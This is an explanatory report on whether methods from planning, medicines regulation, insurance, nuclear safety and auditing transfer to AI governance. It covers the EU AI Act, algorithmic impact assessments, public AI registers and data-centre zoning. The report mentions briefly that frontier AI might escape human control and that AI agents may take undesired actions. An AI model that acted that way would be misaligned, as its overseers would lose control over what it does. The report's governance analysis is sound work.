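# What established professions can and cannot contribute to AI risk governance

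## What would it mean for a profession's methods to transfer to AI?

AI risk governance is the body of laws, institutions and company practices that aim to limit harm from artificial intelligence. It is young, and several older professions have spent decades managing dangerous products, buildings and trades. Researchers and legislators have begun to borrow from them, partly because they doubt that AI companies do enough on their own. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote that the companies' safety frameworks often lack the systematic rigour of other high-risk industries. The professions in question, with the methods they are best known for, are these:

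- Planners study whom a project may affect before anyone approves it (impact assessment), and fix in advance which uses a district allows (zoning).
- Medicines regulators keep a drug off the market until they have judged the trial evidence (premarket approval), then collect reports of harm from its use (post-market surveillance).
- Public health officials track outbreaks, and biosafety officers set containment rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.
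- Actuaries set premiums from the estimated frequency and size of losses, and insurers attach conditions to the cover they sell.
- Standards writers turn general legal duties into technical specifications that a company can follow and an inspector can check.
- Safety engineers, notably in nuclear power and aviation, calculate how often accidents will happen and write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
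- Auditors and bank examiners check a company's records and controls independently of the managers who run it.

Transfer means the use of one field's method in another. Whether it succeeds depends a good deal on which AI one has in mind.

### Two kinds of AI, one European law

*Essential Services*, a European Commission page of worked cases, describes an AI system that a benefits office might use to work out whether an applicant qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much and for how long. The system then recommends a decision to a case handler. Employers use CV-sorting software in much the same way. Each of these systems has one task, a known deployer (the organisation that uses it, not the developer that built it) and an identifiable person who loses out if it makes a mistake.

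A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has no single use. Officials also fear far more serious harms from it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. A benefits office can compare its system's refusals with the ones a tribunal later overturns, but there is no similar record of past cases for AI-assisted biological attacks.

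The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers both kinds under separate rules. The European Commission describes four levels of risk for AI systems: nine banned practices, such as social scoring; high-risk systems, which carry strict duties; systems such as chatbots, whose providers must tell people that they are dealing with a machine; and everything else, including spam filters, which the Act does not regulate. "High-risk" is a legal category based on a system's intended purpose, as in EU product safety law. Under *Article 6*, as published by the European Commission, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs a third-party check under EU product law, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which spans eight areas including employment, education, credit, public benefits and policing. A listed system is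 exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks, keep logs and documentation, and allow for human oversight, though a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products.

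A small difference in what a system does can determine whether it is high-risk or exempt. In the European Commission's examples, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim for care benefits is high-risk, but one that only looks up the applicant's age is exempt. Software that translates the application is also exempt.

The Act uses a different label for frontier models. It presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and it requires the provider to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A model's power alone therefore does not make it "high-risk" in the Act's sense, but the way its provider markets it can. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are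 not binding, classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes those uses.

### Adoption, function and effect

Whether a method has transferred to AI depends on its adoption, function and effect. Adoption means that a legislature, regulator or company has taken up the method for AI. Function means that the method works as designed, so that, for example, assessors find the problems and insurance premiums track the losses. Effect means that AI companies or users change their behavior in the way intended, or that harm falls.

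A method can be adopted without being done competently, influencing decisions or reducing harm. Parliament can require audits that nobody is competent to perform, and a company can commission an excellent assessment but make its decisions without waiting for it. Evidence of adoption is also easier to get than evidence of quality or effect. Anyone can read a statute, but judging an assessment takes expertise, and showing that it reduced harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without it.

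American export controls on encryption show that a method can be fully adopted in a new field and still only partly work. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, describes how the US government applied arms control to software. For about two decades it classed encryption products as munitions, and products with strong encryption had to pass a national security review before anyone could sell them abroad. The controls very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption around the world, but motivated users, who probably worried the security agencies most, still got it. American software firms lost sales to foreign rivals, and technical standards kept a weak "export-grade" option that left security holes for years afterwards. The controls therefore mostly changed the conduct of people who were not their target. Vermeer takes much of this from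 a 1996 National Research Council report that was critical of the controls, so the economic losses in particular may be less certain than they look.

### What the methods rely on

In their home fields these methods usually rest on four conditions.

The object has to stay the same after someone has checked it. A tablet sold ten years after approval contains the same active substance as the tablets in the trials. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, relies on this when it approves a generic copy of an existing drug without consulting its expert advisory commission. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), which compares AI with the UK's regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, points out that AI systems change as models learn from new data, as developers update them and as people find unforeseen uses for them. Even an unchanged system can perform very differently in a new setting.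 The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but providers and regulators can disagree about what counts as substantial.

For a profession's methods to transfer to AI, failures have to be visible and someone has to count them. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines to the UK regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme. If statistical analysis shows a disproportionate number of reports for one drug, the regulator can investigate and withdraw the drug's authorisation. This depends on patients noticing that they feel ill and knowing what they took. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, may never learn that software ranked her. Catastrophic AI failures may have no precedent to count, and the absence of past cases is only weak evidence of safety.

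Insurance depends most on a further condition, that losses are independent of each other. If n policies have independent losses, each with standard deviation σ, the average loss per policy has standard deviation σ/√n. With 10,000 policies that is 1% of σ, and the insurer can set a premium with some confidence. If instead every pair of losses has correlation ρ, the standard deviation becomes σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below σ√ρ. A correlation of only 0.01 keeps it above 10% of σ, however many policies the insurer sells. Banking supervisors learned from the crisis of 2007–8 to distrust assumptions of independence. The Bank of England now runs annual stress tests of whether each large institution would survive several serious but realistic events at once. Davies and Smakman suggest that AI regulators may need something similar. The case for such tests is clear where thousands of firms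 build on the same few models, because a flaw in one model affects all its users at once.

Finally, somebody must have the power to say no. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. In all four, according to Özcan's summary, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies must demonstrate that their products meet that standard, and inspectors check at the start and again later. AI companies, by contrast, mostly governed themselves under voluntary commitments. That description is now dated in Europe, where since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines. How often the EU's AI Act will lead to refusals in practice is open to dispute. One scholarly critique,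 *The European Union's AI Act*, objects that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to the AI providers themselves. British climate policy shows what can happen without a power to refuse. According to Davies and Smakman, the government's early emissions targets were not binding and achieved little, which was one reason Parliament passed a binding law in 2008.

### Four traits that strain these conditions

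Malcolm Murray is head of research at SaferAI and a co-author of the framework by Campos and colleagues. His article *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) names four traits of AI risk that, in his view, no other single field of risk combines, and for each trait it proposes a field to learn from.

A new AI model every few months can make earlier risk calculations and checks obsolete, and leave incident records describing models that developers have already replaced. Murray suggests learning from finance, where each type of risk has a named owner and the owners meet regularly as a committee.

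AI risk also involves adversaries, who he says include malicious users and AI agents that take undesired actions. Attackers adapt to defences, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. A trick that works on one copy of a model will also tend to work on every other copy, so successful attacks on different copies are not independent events. He points to cybersecurity, whose FAIR framework analyses the attacker and the organisation's defences separately.

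AI's harms range from abusive images to biological weapons, and no tester can try every use or design a single form for reporting every failure. Large companies face a similarly broad mix of legal, supply and staffing risks, and use both internal and external auditors to track them.

The harm from an attack that AI made possible falls on society, not on the developer or its customer. Neither of them therefore has enough reason to refuse the sale, so someone else has to have the power to block it. Murray offers environmental risk assessment as a model, which weighs several kinds of harm and evidence together.

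Murray's article is short and argues from examples, and it seems too quick to conclude that slow-changing industries such as nuclear power are probably the wrong place to look for methods. Nuclear operators must demonstrate safety before they act, and that rule does not depend on reactors changing slowly, even if the calculations behind the demonstration do. The traits also fit frontier models far better than systems that make decisions about people. A benefits system has a fixed purpose and one deployer, and its main adversaries are fraudulent claimants. Independence can still fail there, because one bad rule affects every applicant it covers.

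Davies and Smakman are less inclined to treat AI as special. They list complexity, unpredictability, dynamism, opacity and uncertainty as the features that make AI hard to regulate, and find many of them in medicines, finance and climate policy too. This is compatible with Murray's position, which is only that the combination is new.

### What comparisons with other technologies have found

Scholars have studied the comparison between AI and nuclear technology more than most others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by problem: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The work on domestic regulation is fairly recent and the most hopeful. It uses nuclear and aviation regulators as models for oversight, liability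 and incident reporting.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful despite their differences, because copying an institution is only one use of the comparison. The usual objection is that the two fields differ too much, and Hatz accepts the differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology that states controlled from early on, and inspectors can track their materials. Private firms lead in AI, which is general-purpose software, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

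Analogies also supply concepts and warnings. Some strategists have reworked mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. The warnings include the Baruch Plan, the American proposal to put atomic energy under an international body, which failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in the American lead. Scholars have mostly learned from proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency why software is harder to inspect than uranium. Hatz adds that the radical plans of the 1940s make bold proposals easier to discuss today.

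Borrowing a method's logic falls between copying the method and taking it as a warning. Several writers propose controlling advanced chips as governments control fissile material, but they concede that chips give off no radiation to detect and that the leak of a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it work) has no nuclear counterpart.

Hatz's review excluded works that made no recommendations or engaged too little with a nuclear case, so it probably over-represents scholars who find the analogy useful. The 43 works it covers show how scholars use the analogy, but not whether anyone has acted on it or what effect that had.

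Vermeer compared encryption with three other technologies. He chose all four mainly because influential people already propose them as models for AI. The table gives his ratings and the outcomes he reports. "Dual use" means having both civilian and military uses.

| Technology | Safety or security risk | Dual use | High barriers to entry | Controllable physical assets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
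| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ten states acquired weapons; President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
| Internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes | Private bodies set open standards; governments lost some control |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | Government largely dismantled its export controls; security holes lingered |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No (as of 1975) | No | Yes | Research pause of the 1970s held; a scientist broke the rules in 2018 |

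Encryption is the only case that Vermeer calls a cautionary tale and the only one without physical assets to control. This fits his view that governments control things more easily than information, but four cases cannot prove it, and genetic engineering fits it less well. In the 1970s, biologists paused certain recombinant DNA experiments until a conference of about 140 people at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. By then more parties had an interest in the research, commercial interests were larger, and the dispute had moved from laboratory safety to ethics, where agreement is harder to reach. Embryos themselves had not become harder to control. Vermeer infers that a moratorium on AI research would fail without consensus on the risks, and notes that many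 signatories of the 2023 call for one ignored it themselves.

His advice therefore depends on the kind of AI. Nuclear-style institutions might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, while the internet's private standard-setting might suit AI that poses little risk. For AI that is both cheap and dangerous, he prefers the geneticists' example and warns against repeating the encryption controls. A single frontier model can move from the expensive category to the cheap one, because training it takes costly chips that a government can trace, but anyone can copy its weights once the developer publishes them.

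## Have impact assessments changed how AI systems are built or used?

Planners have relied on impact assessments for more than fifty years, and since 2019 several governments have required or encouraged them for AI. Nearly all of these efforts concern systems that help make decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a visa or a loan. The method fits frontier models poorly because they have no single use to assess.

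Even for decision systems, rules on impact assessments have spread much faster than completed assessments. Staff have sometimes learned important things about their own systems by doing an assessment. None of the studies of AI assessments discussed below measured whether the people affected by the systems were better off.

### How environmental impact assessment works

The model for most later kinds of impact assessment is the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, or NEPA. It binds federal agencies, and it reaches private projects such as pipelines when these need federal money or a federal permit. The procedure that agencies followed in 2018, when the research institute AI Now adapted it to algorithms, had five steps:

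1. **Screening.** The agency judged whether the project might significantly affect the environment. Unless the project belonged to a standard exempt category, a "no" required a written explanation, which opponents could challenge in court.
2. **Scoping.** The agency asked the public and other agencies which effects and which alternatives it should study.
3. **Alternatives.** It compared the proposal with other reasonable ways of meeting the same need, always including the option of doing nothing.
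4. **Comment.** It published a draft, took comments and answered them in the final version.
5. **Decision and review.** It announced its decision with reasons. People whom the project would harm could sue, and a judge could send the study back and hold up the project.

Two changes in 2025 loosened this procedure. The White House withdrew the shared regulations that several of the steps were based on and left agencies to write their own, and the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on how broad a study must be.

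The studies can be demanding. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) notes that wildlife biologists, chemists and archaeologists may all work on one. They estimate, for example, how much pollution a river would carry with and without the project. The paper also says that NEPA empowers agencies to demand changes from private developers, but this overstates the act. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. An agency that predicts serious damage and goes ahead anyway has complied with the act. Any power to refuse a permit comes from other laws, such as those on clean water. NEPA mostly adds publicity and the threat of delay, since an agency that ignores an obvious alternative risks losing years in court.

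### What AI Now proposed and what governments kept

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from AI Now, sets out a procedure for American public agencies that want to buy or build automated decision systems. Its summary calls the procedure "similar to an environmental impact assessment". An agency would review a system before acquiring it, disclose the system and its own assessment to the public, and take comments. During a challenge period, people could then complain to an oversight body or a court that the agency had hidden a system or neglected its duties. The agency would renew the assessment at intervals. Agencies often buy software whose workings the vendor keeps as a trade secret, but having to answer to the public would give them a reason to demand openness from vendors.

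The table compares NEPA's main steps, as of 2018, with AI Now's proposal and the two official schemes discussed most in this section.

| Step | NEPA | AI Now's proposal | Canada's assessment | EU AI Act, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what needs study | Agency decides, subject to challenge | Agency applies a published definition | A score sets the level of scrutiny | The law lists the uses and the deployers |
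| Alternatives, including doing nothing | Full comparison | No separate step | Agency gives its reasons for automating | Not among the required contents |
| Public comment | On the draft | Yes | Agency reports whom it consulted | Not required |
| Outside challenge to the assessment | Courts | Oversight body, then courts | No dedicated route | No dedicated route |
| Updating | After major changes | At intervals | On a schedule and after changes | When the contents go out of date |

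Governments kept the self-assessment and some form of publication. Canada also improved on NEPA by requiring scheduled updates, which suits software that changes after it is assessed. Both official schemes mostly dropped the steps that let outsiders take part, and they dropped the full study of alternatives. The loss of that study may matter more than it seems, because a department that assesses only one option will tend to find ways of adjusting it, while one that has to compare the software with hiring more caseworkers might decide not to buy it.

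### Canada's assessment, worked through

Canada's federal departments have had to assess automated decision systems since 2019, under a directive of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026) is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and publishes the second completed questionnaire.

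Suppose a department plans software that scores applications for a disability benefit and recommends approval or refusal. The maximum scores below are official, but the scores in the last column are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Invented benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
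| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **95** |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points: 10 for consultations and 67 for measures such as audit trails, checks on data quality and a way for applicants to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (61.6) deducts 15% from its raw score. If it earns less, it deducts nothing. The invented department has 62 points, so its score falls from 95 to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum of 169.

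That percentage determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) 76% and above. The benefits system is at Level II. With one fewer mitigation point, it would have kept its raw score, 56% of the maximum, and been at Level III.

At every level, the department must consult its lawyers, test the system, monitor the outcomes and give applicants a way to challenge decisions. Other requirements, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement, become stricter as the level rises. The directive allows software to decide alone at Levels I and II but requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. In the example, a single point on the mitigation questions determines whether a person must approve the refusal of a disability benefit. That point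 would make the same difference for any system with a raw score between 86 and 99.

The scoring has other odd results. Data questions carry slightly more weight than questions about effects on people, so a system with the maximum score for both "impact" and "decision" and nothing elsewhere would get only 60 points, or 36%, and count as moderate. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions a department lowers its score by not knowing how its system works.

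However, the questionnaire is public, every department uses the same one, and the secretariat that maintains it also oversees compliance. A fixed score also gives officials less room to argue their way out of a duty than an open-ended judgment would. The questionnaire is a reasonable way to sort systems for closer review, but a poor substitute for that review.

### What public registers and inventories show

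Published records partly show whether agencies do the assessments. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the entries for all 409 systems in it, from 42 organisations, and found that few showed signs of a completed impact assessment. The paper also cites a separate count by the Starling Centre at Western University, which found that only 4% of 303 automated tools, about a dozen, had a publicly available government assessment.

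These figures do not measure how often departments disobey the directive. About 86% of the registered systems serve government employees, and many are translation, search or drafting tools that make no decisions about people, so the directive may not cover them. Of all registered systems, including internal tools, 44% were still in development and had not reached the stage when a department must publish an assessment. The individual cases are more worrying. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags travellers and goods as high-risk, draws on 28 personal data banks, more than any other system in the register, yet Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags. Chinook, which the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications, does not appear in the register under that name.

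In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (November 2026), Das, Vashistha and colleagues followed the same systems through the lists of AI uses that US federal agencies must publish each year. The lists grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. The entries had no lasting identifiers, so the researchers matched them by title and description, checked doubtful pairs manually, and obtained 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025.

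In 2024, agencies classed 272 of the matched uses as affecting people's rights or safety. A year later, 44 of these, about one in six, fell outside the new "high-impact" category, so agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. Sixteen of the 44 required a written justification. Agencies classed the other 28 directly as "not high-impact", which required no justification, and gave no reason for 18 of them. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its uses that needed a justification. Two offices listed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, but only one classed it as high-impact.

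Agencies had to answer the question about impact assessments in both years for only 26 matched uses. They answered it both times for 17 and only in 2024 for the other nine. No use had an answer only in 2025. The sample is very small, and a blank in 2025 does not prove that an agency abandoned the assessment. Some reclassifications may also be correct, since the government changed its criteria between the two lists. The stronger finding is that US agencies controlled the threshold for scrutiny and could move an AI system below it without explanation. Under NEPA, an agency that finds no significant effect generally has to defend that finding, in court if necessary.

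Evidence in the same study suggests that assessments come too late. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that it would identify the potential impacts of a résumé-screening tool during a future AI impact assessment. Das and colleagues found such promises even for systems already in use. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 45% of the high-impact systems in operation, almost all of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to news reports cited in the study, that department later completed its answers for most uses and moved the rest into categories that do not need them.

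Impact assessments cover almost no general-purpose tools. In 2025 the government moved common commercial AI products to a separate file, in which each agency reports only whether it uses AI for tasks such as summarising reports. Of 45 agencies, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but the file has no questions about what data agencies give it or who checks its output. It is unclear how an assessment that starts from a particular use would cover a product with thousands of uses.

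### What happens when officials do an assessment

Registers can be used to check whether an assessment exists, but not how good it was. More detail is available from the Netherlands, where Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the interior ministry in 2021. Civil servants, lawyers and technical staff work through its questions together and weigh an algorithm's expected benefits against its effects on rights such as privacy and equal treatment.

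Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024), in *FRAIA in action*, report on fifteen pilots they guided, mostly in 2023. Groups had three to twenty people, and the standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days. Participants who had doubted the assessment's usefulness were pleasantly surprised. Many said they had learned how colleagues had made choices about the algorithm, and one organisation found problems that needed action beyond the project. In some pilots, the group found no threat to fundamental rights but raised ethical objections serious enough to send the case back to the people responsible.

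That is some of the most direct evidence that an assessment can influence a decision about an algorithm, but it comes from favourable conditions. The organisations volunteered, outside experts led the sessions, and one of the report's authors, Iris Muis, had helped write the assessment. Even so, the organisers struggled to find enough participants. Those who took part found the process slow, sometimes could not tell when they had answered a question adequately, and thought it impossible to do a full assessment for every potentially risky algorithm. Straatman and colleagues see the FRAIA as a way to structure a discussion, and do not think it is enough to prove to outsiders that an algorithm is acceptable. They also warn that staff may treat it as a formality if their organisation requires a completed one before deploying a system.

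A later case shows why outsiders might want proof. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), by de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, examines Avola, software that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers in a Dutch city. The researchers interviewed four municipal staff and held workshops with a wider group that included ombudsman staff and civil society organisations, eight participants in all. The city's public register recorded only that officials had completed a FRAIA and a data protection assessment, but the researchers obtained the FRAIA itself.

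They found no evidence of rights violations in it, but they did find large gaps. When officials were asked how they measured Avola's errors, they wrote that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The city did not track error rates. The assessment also recorded that the city lacked proper tools for evaluating and auditing the algorithm, and the city deployed it anyway. The interviewers asked staff why, and whether any action had followed the assessment, but the published findings do not answer either question. One official blamed the thin answers on limited expertise and resources. The city also lacked the capacity to involve citizens.

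This example covers one tool in one city, whose staff were unusually open in sharing the document. The assessment served part of its purpose by recording a known weakness. But people outside the city government could read it only through a freedom of information request, and the city did not have to fix the weakness before going ahead.

### Do the "impacts" match the harms?

Better resources might fix the gaps in the Avola assessment, but Metcalf and colleagues think the problem is more basic. They distinguish harms, which particular people suffer, from impacts, which are the measures an organisation agrees to report. An environmental assessor measures pollutants in the groundwater, while the harm is a child's illness. People can be harmed even when the measured impact is within permitted limits, as when regulators allowed levels of lead exposure that later research linked to damage in children.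 With AI, the reported impact might be a difference in error rates between two groups of claimants, which doesn't show whether a claimant lost her flat while waiting for an appeal.

Their second argument is that an assessment makes an organisation accountable only if another body has the power to judge it and demand changes. When a company or agency judges itself, it gradually defines what the law requires, and tends to settle on whatever is easy to document.

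Metcalf and colleagues' main example is a 2018 assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, which the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility carried out with the company. By then 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh, and critics accused Facebook of playing a key role in spreading the hatred that drove them out. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessors described effects on abstract rights such as security and privacy but did not mention the refugee crisis. The assessment did change the company's conduct after the harm had occurred, as Facebook removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military partly in response to it.

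The distinction between impacts and harms is convincing, though it applies to any rule that relies on measurement. A regulator cannot write a rule for every case in which someone loses a flat, but a rough proxy can still identify the worst systems. The argument about power matters more for designing AI assessments, because a legislature can act on it by giving someone else the authority to reject the assessments.

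Legal scholar Andrew Selbst is more hopeful about self-assessment, though he expects companies to resist it. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he gives it two aims. The first is to make companies consider social effects while they can still change the design. He expects this to work badly at first, because only the company knows its system well, and its managers will interpret the requirement according to their usual concerns about profit and liability. The second is to create records of what companies tested and decided, so that regulators can write better rules later. He argues that this second aim doesn't require full compliance. Over time, routine documentation might also change what engineers consider normal practice.

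The evidence since then supports the pessimistic part of Selbst's account better than the hopeful part. Regulators can learn only from records they can read and compare, but answers disappeared from the American inventories from one year to the next, and the Dutch register did not include the assessment at all. However, nearly all this evidence comes from public agencies, and Selbst was writing about companies.

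Defenders of impact assessments can point to their effects inside organisations. Esther Nieuwenhuizen, whose research on Dutch algorithm registers de Troya and colleagues cite, found that the duty to publish led organisations to take stock of their algorithms and check that they had safeguards. She called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Metcalf and colleagues concede that self-study is better than no study.

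### The law in Europe and Colorado

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Private employers that use software to sort CVs are generally not covered, although the Act classes such software as high-risk. Before first use, the deployer must describe the system's purpose and planned use, who may be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what it will do if things go wrong (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). India has no statutory AI assessment.

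This duty, like the Act's others for listed high-risk systems, applies only from 2 December 2027. Deployers will then have to notify the national supervisor of the results, but won't have to wait for its approval. Public bodies will also have to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, which is more than the Dutch register provided in the Avola case.

Scholars disagree about what Article 27 should measure. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) criticises it for covering the effect on fundamental rights only indirectly. Metcalf and colleagues would probably see an advantage in Article 27's wording, because a deployer that has to name specific risks of harm stays closer to what people actually suffer. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns against one-off compliance documents and proposes that organisations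 keep tracking errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints while a system is in use.

Five of the privacy professionals interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) had already done a fundamental rights assessment. The two who named their method had both used the Dutch instrument. Interviewees worried that human rights risks are hard to measure, and one feared "invading some other team's scope". ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on AI impact assessment, offers a method that may help with measurement, but managers have to decide which team is responsible for the assessments.

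Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered private companies much more broadly than EU law does. It would have required businesses that used high-risk AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance or health care to assess it for the risk of discrimination every year and after any substantial modification. Legislators first postponed the law from February to June 2026, then repealed the assessment duty through SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, before it took effect.

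Supporters of repeal objected mainly to cost and complexity. Governor Jared Polis had publicly expressed reservations when he signed the 2024 law. He feared it would burden developers and add to a patchwork of state rules, and he disliked that it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent. Business groups argued that small firms would have to assess software they had bought and did not understand. The Trump administration claimed the law might push AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal outcomes.

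Consumer and labour groups defended the duty, arguing that discrimination by software is hard to see from outside. A rejected applicant can sue under existing civil rights law, but only if she suspects discrimination, and a company that never has to test its system may not know about it either. The complaint about small firms has some merit, but it is an argument for giving developers more of the work. Because the duty never applied, Colorado produced no data on what the assessments would have cost or how much discrimination they would have found.

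## Can zoning and planning permission be applied to AI?

An environmental study makes an agency examine the effects of its actions beforehand, but a planning authority can refuse permission. American councils have begun to use this power against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. In 2026 they helped to stop projects worth tens of billions of dollars. Their decisions concern land, electricity, water and noise, not the models themselves. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by use, somewhat as a zoning code sorts buildings, but hardly anyone has worked out in detail what zoning for AI models would involve.

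### Two ways to control land

Under American zoning, a local government divides its territory into districts and publishes the uses and building sizes allowed in each. An owner whose project fits the code can build "by right", which means officials check the plans against the rules and cannot refuse the project just because they dislike it. In Britain, a committee of elected councillors judges each significant project on its merits, guided but not bound by the local plan. Cheshire (2023), in *An International Perspective on the U.S. Zoning System*, adds that much of continental Europe is more rule-bound than America. Plans there set the use of every parcel, and permission is almost automatic for a project that follows them.

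British developers therefore face more uncertainty. Between 1979 and 2008, English councils refused on average 25.4% of proposals for ten or more houses, and individual councils' rates ranged from zero to 50.9%. A refused developer can appeal to a national inspectorate, but a large case can take years. The inspectorate grants about a third of some 17,500 appeals a year.

American officials have some discretion too:

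- A variance exempts one site from a rule, usually because the rule would cause its owner unusual hardship.
- A conditional permit covers a use that the code allows in a district only after officials have examined the particular proposal. They can attach conditions, such as limits on opening hours.
- A moratorium is a temporary halt on applications or building of a certain kind, normally to give officials time to write rules.

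*The Land Use Labyrinth* (Berliner, Boden and colleagues, 2020), a paper from a project of the conservative Federalist Society, criticises officials' power to refuse variances and conditional permits on vague grounds such as a neighbourhood's "character".

### What planners decide about data centres

Most American cities and counties can decide where data centres go on private land, but in October 2025 relatively few had specific rules for them, according to the American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World*. One of the few, Fairfax County, Virginia, allows data centres in most commercial and industrial districts, but requires a discretionary permit for those with more than 40,000 square feet of floor area in commercial districts or 80,000 in industrial ones. It bans new data centres within 200 feet of homes. Every applicant must also submit a noise study,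 because cooling equipment can hum almost continuously. Atlanta requires applicants for discretionary permits to submit plans for water and energy use.

Zoning controls data centres' noise better than their electricity and water use. Several data centres can together overwhelm a utility even if each looks acceptable alone, and other bodies usually set electricity rates and approve power lines. The association also warns of "ghost boxes", data centres that stand empty after an AI bust. It suggests copying Ferndale, Washington, where developers of large single-purpose buildings must either plan for the buildings' reuse or post a bond worth 150% of the estimated demolition cost.

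A developer can avoid some of the delay by reusing a building. xAI put its Colossus supercomputer into a former Electrolux factory in Memphis and had 100,000 AI chips running in 122 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI and Data Center Infrastructure Face Zoning Law Hurdles* (2025), an opinion piece by the head of a property technology company. Disputes followed over the site's gas turbines, which residents feared would worsen the air, and the civil rights organisation NAACP sued.

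### What Executive Order 14318 changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), in July 2025. It covers data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that support them. A project also qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if a cabinet secretary designates it.

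The order directs agencies to find or create exemptions from environmental review for these projects. It presumes that federal funding doesn't trigger a review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. The order also offers loans, grants and tax incentives, speeds up federal permits, and opens federal land and military sites to developers. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data centre on public land by amending an existing right-of-way, without a comment period or a new environmental review. In *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, Groetzinger (2026), who writes for a conservation campaign group, questions whether the approval was lawful, which a court may have to decide.

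The order does not override local zoning, as the American Planning Association points out, so a county can still refuse a project that every federal agency supports. The order also sets no conditions on the models trained in a data centre.

Under President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, the government planned to lease federal sites for large AI data centres. Tenants would have had to cooperate with government evaluations of the national security risks of models developed there. This was a lease condition, not a planning rule, but it linked permission to build with scrutiny of the models. President Trump revoked and replaced the order six months later, before anyone had built a data centre under it.

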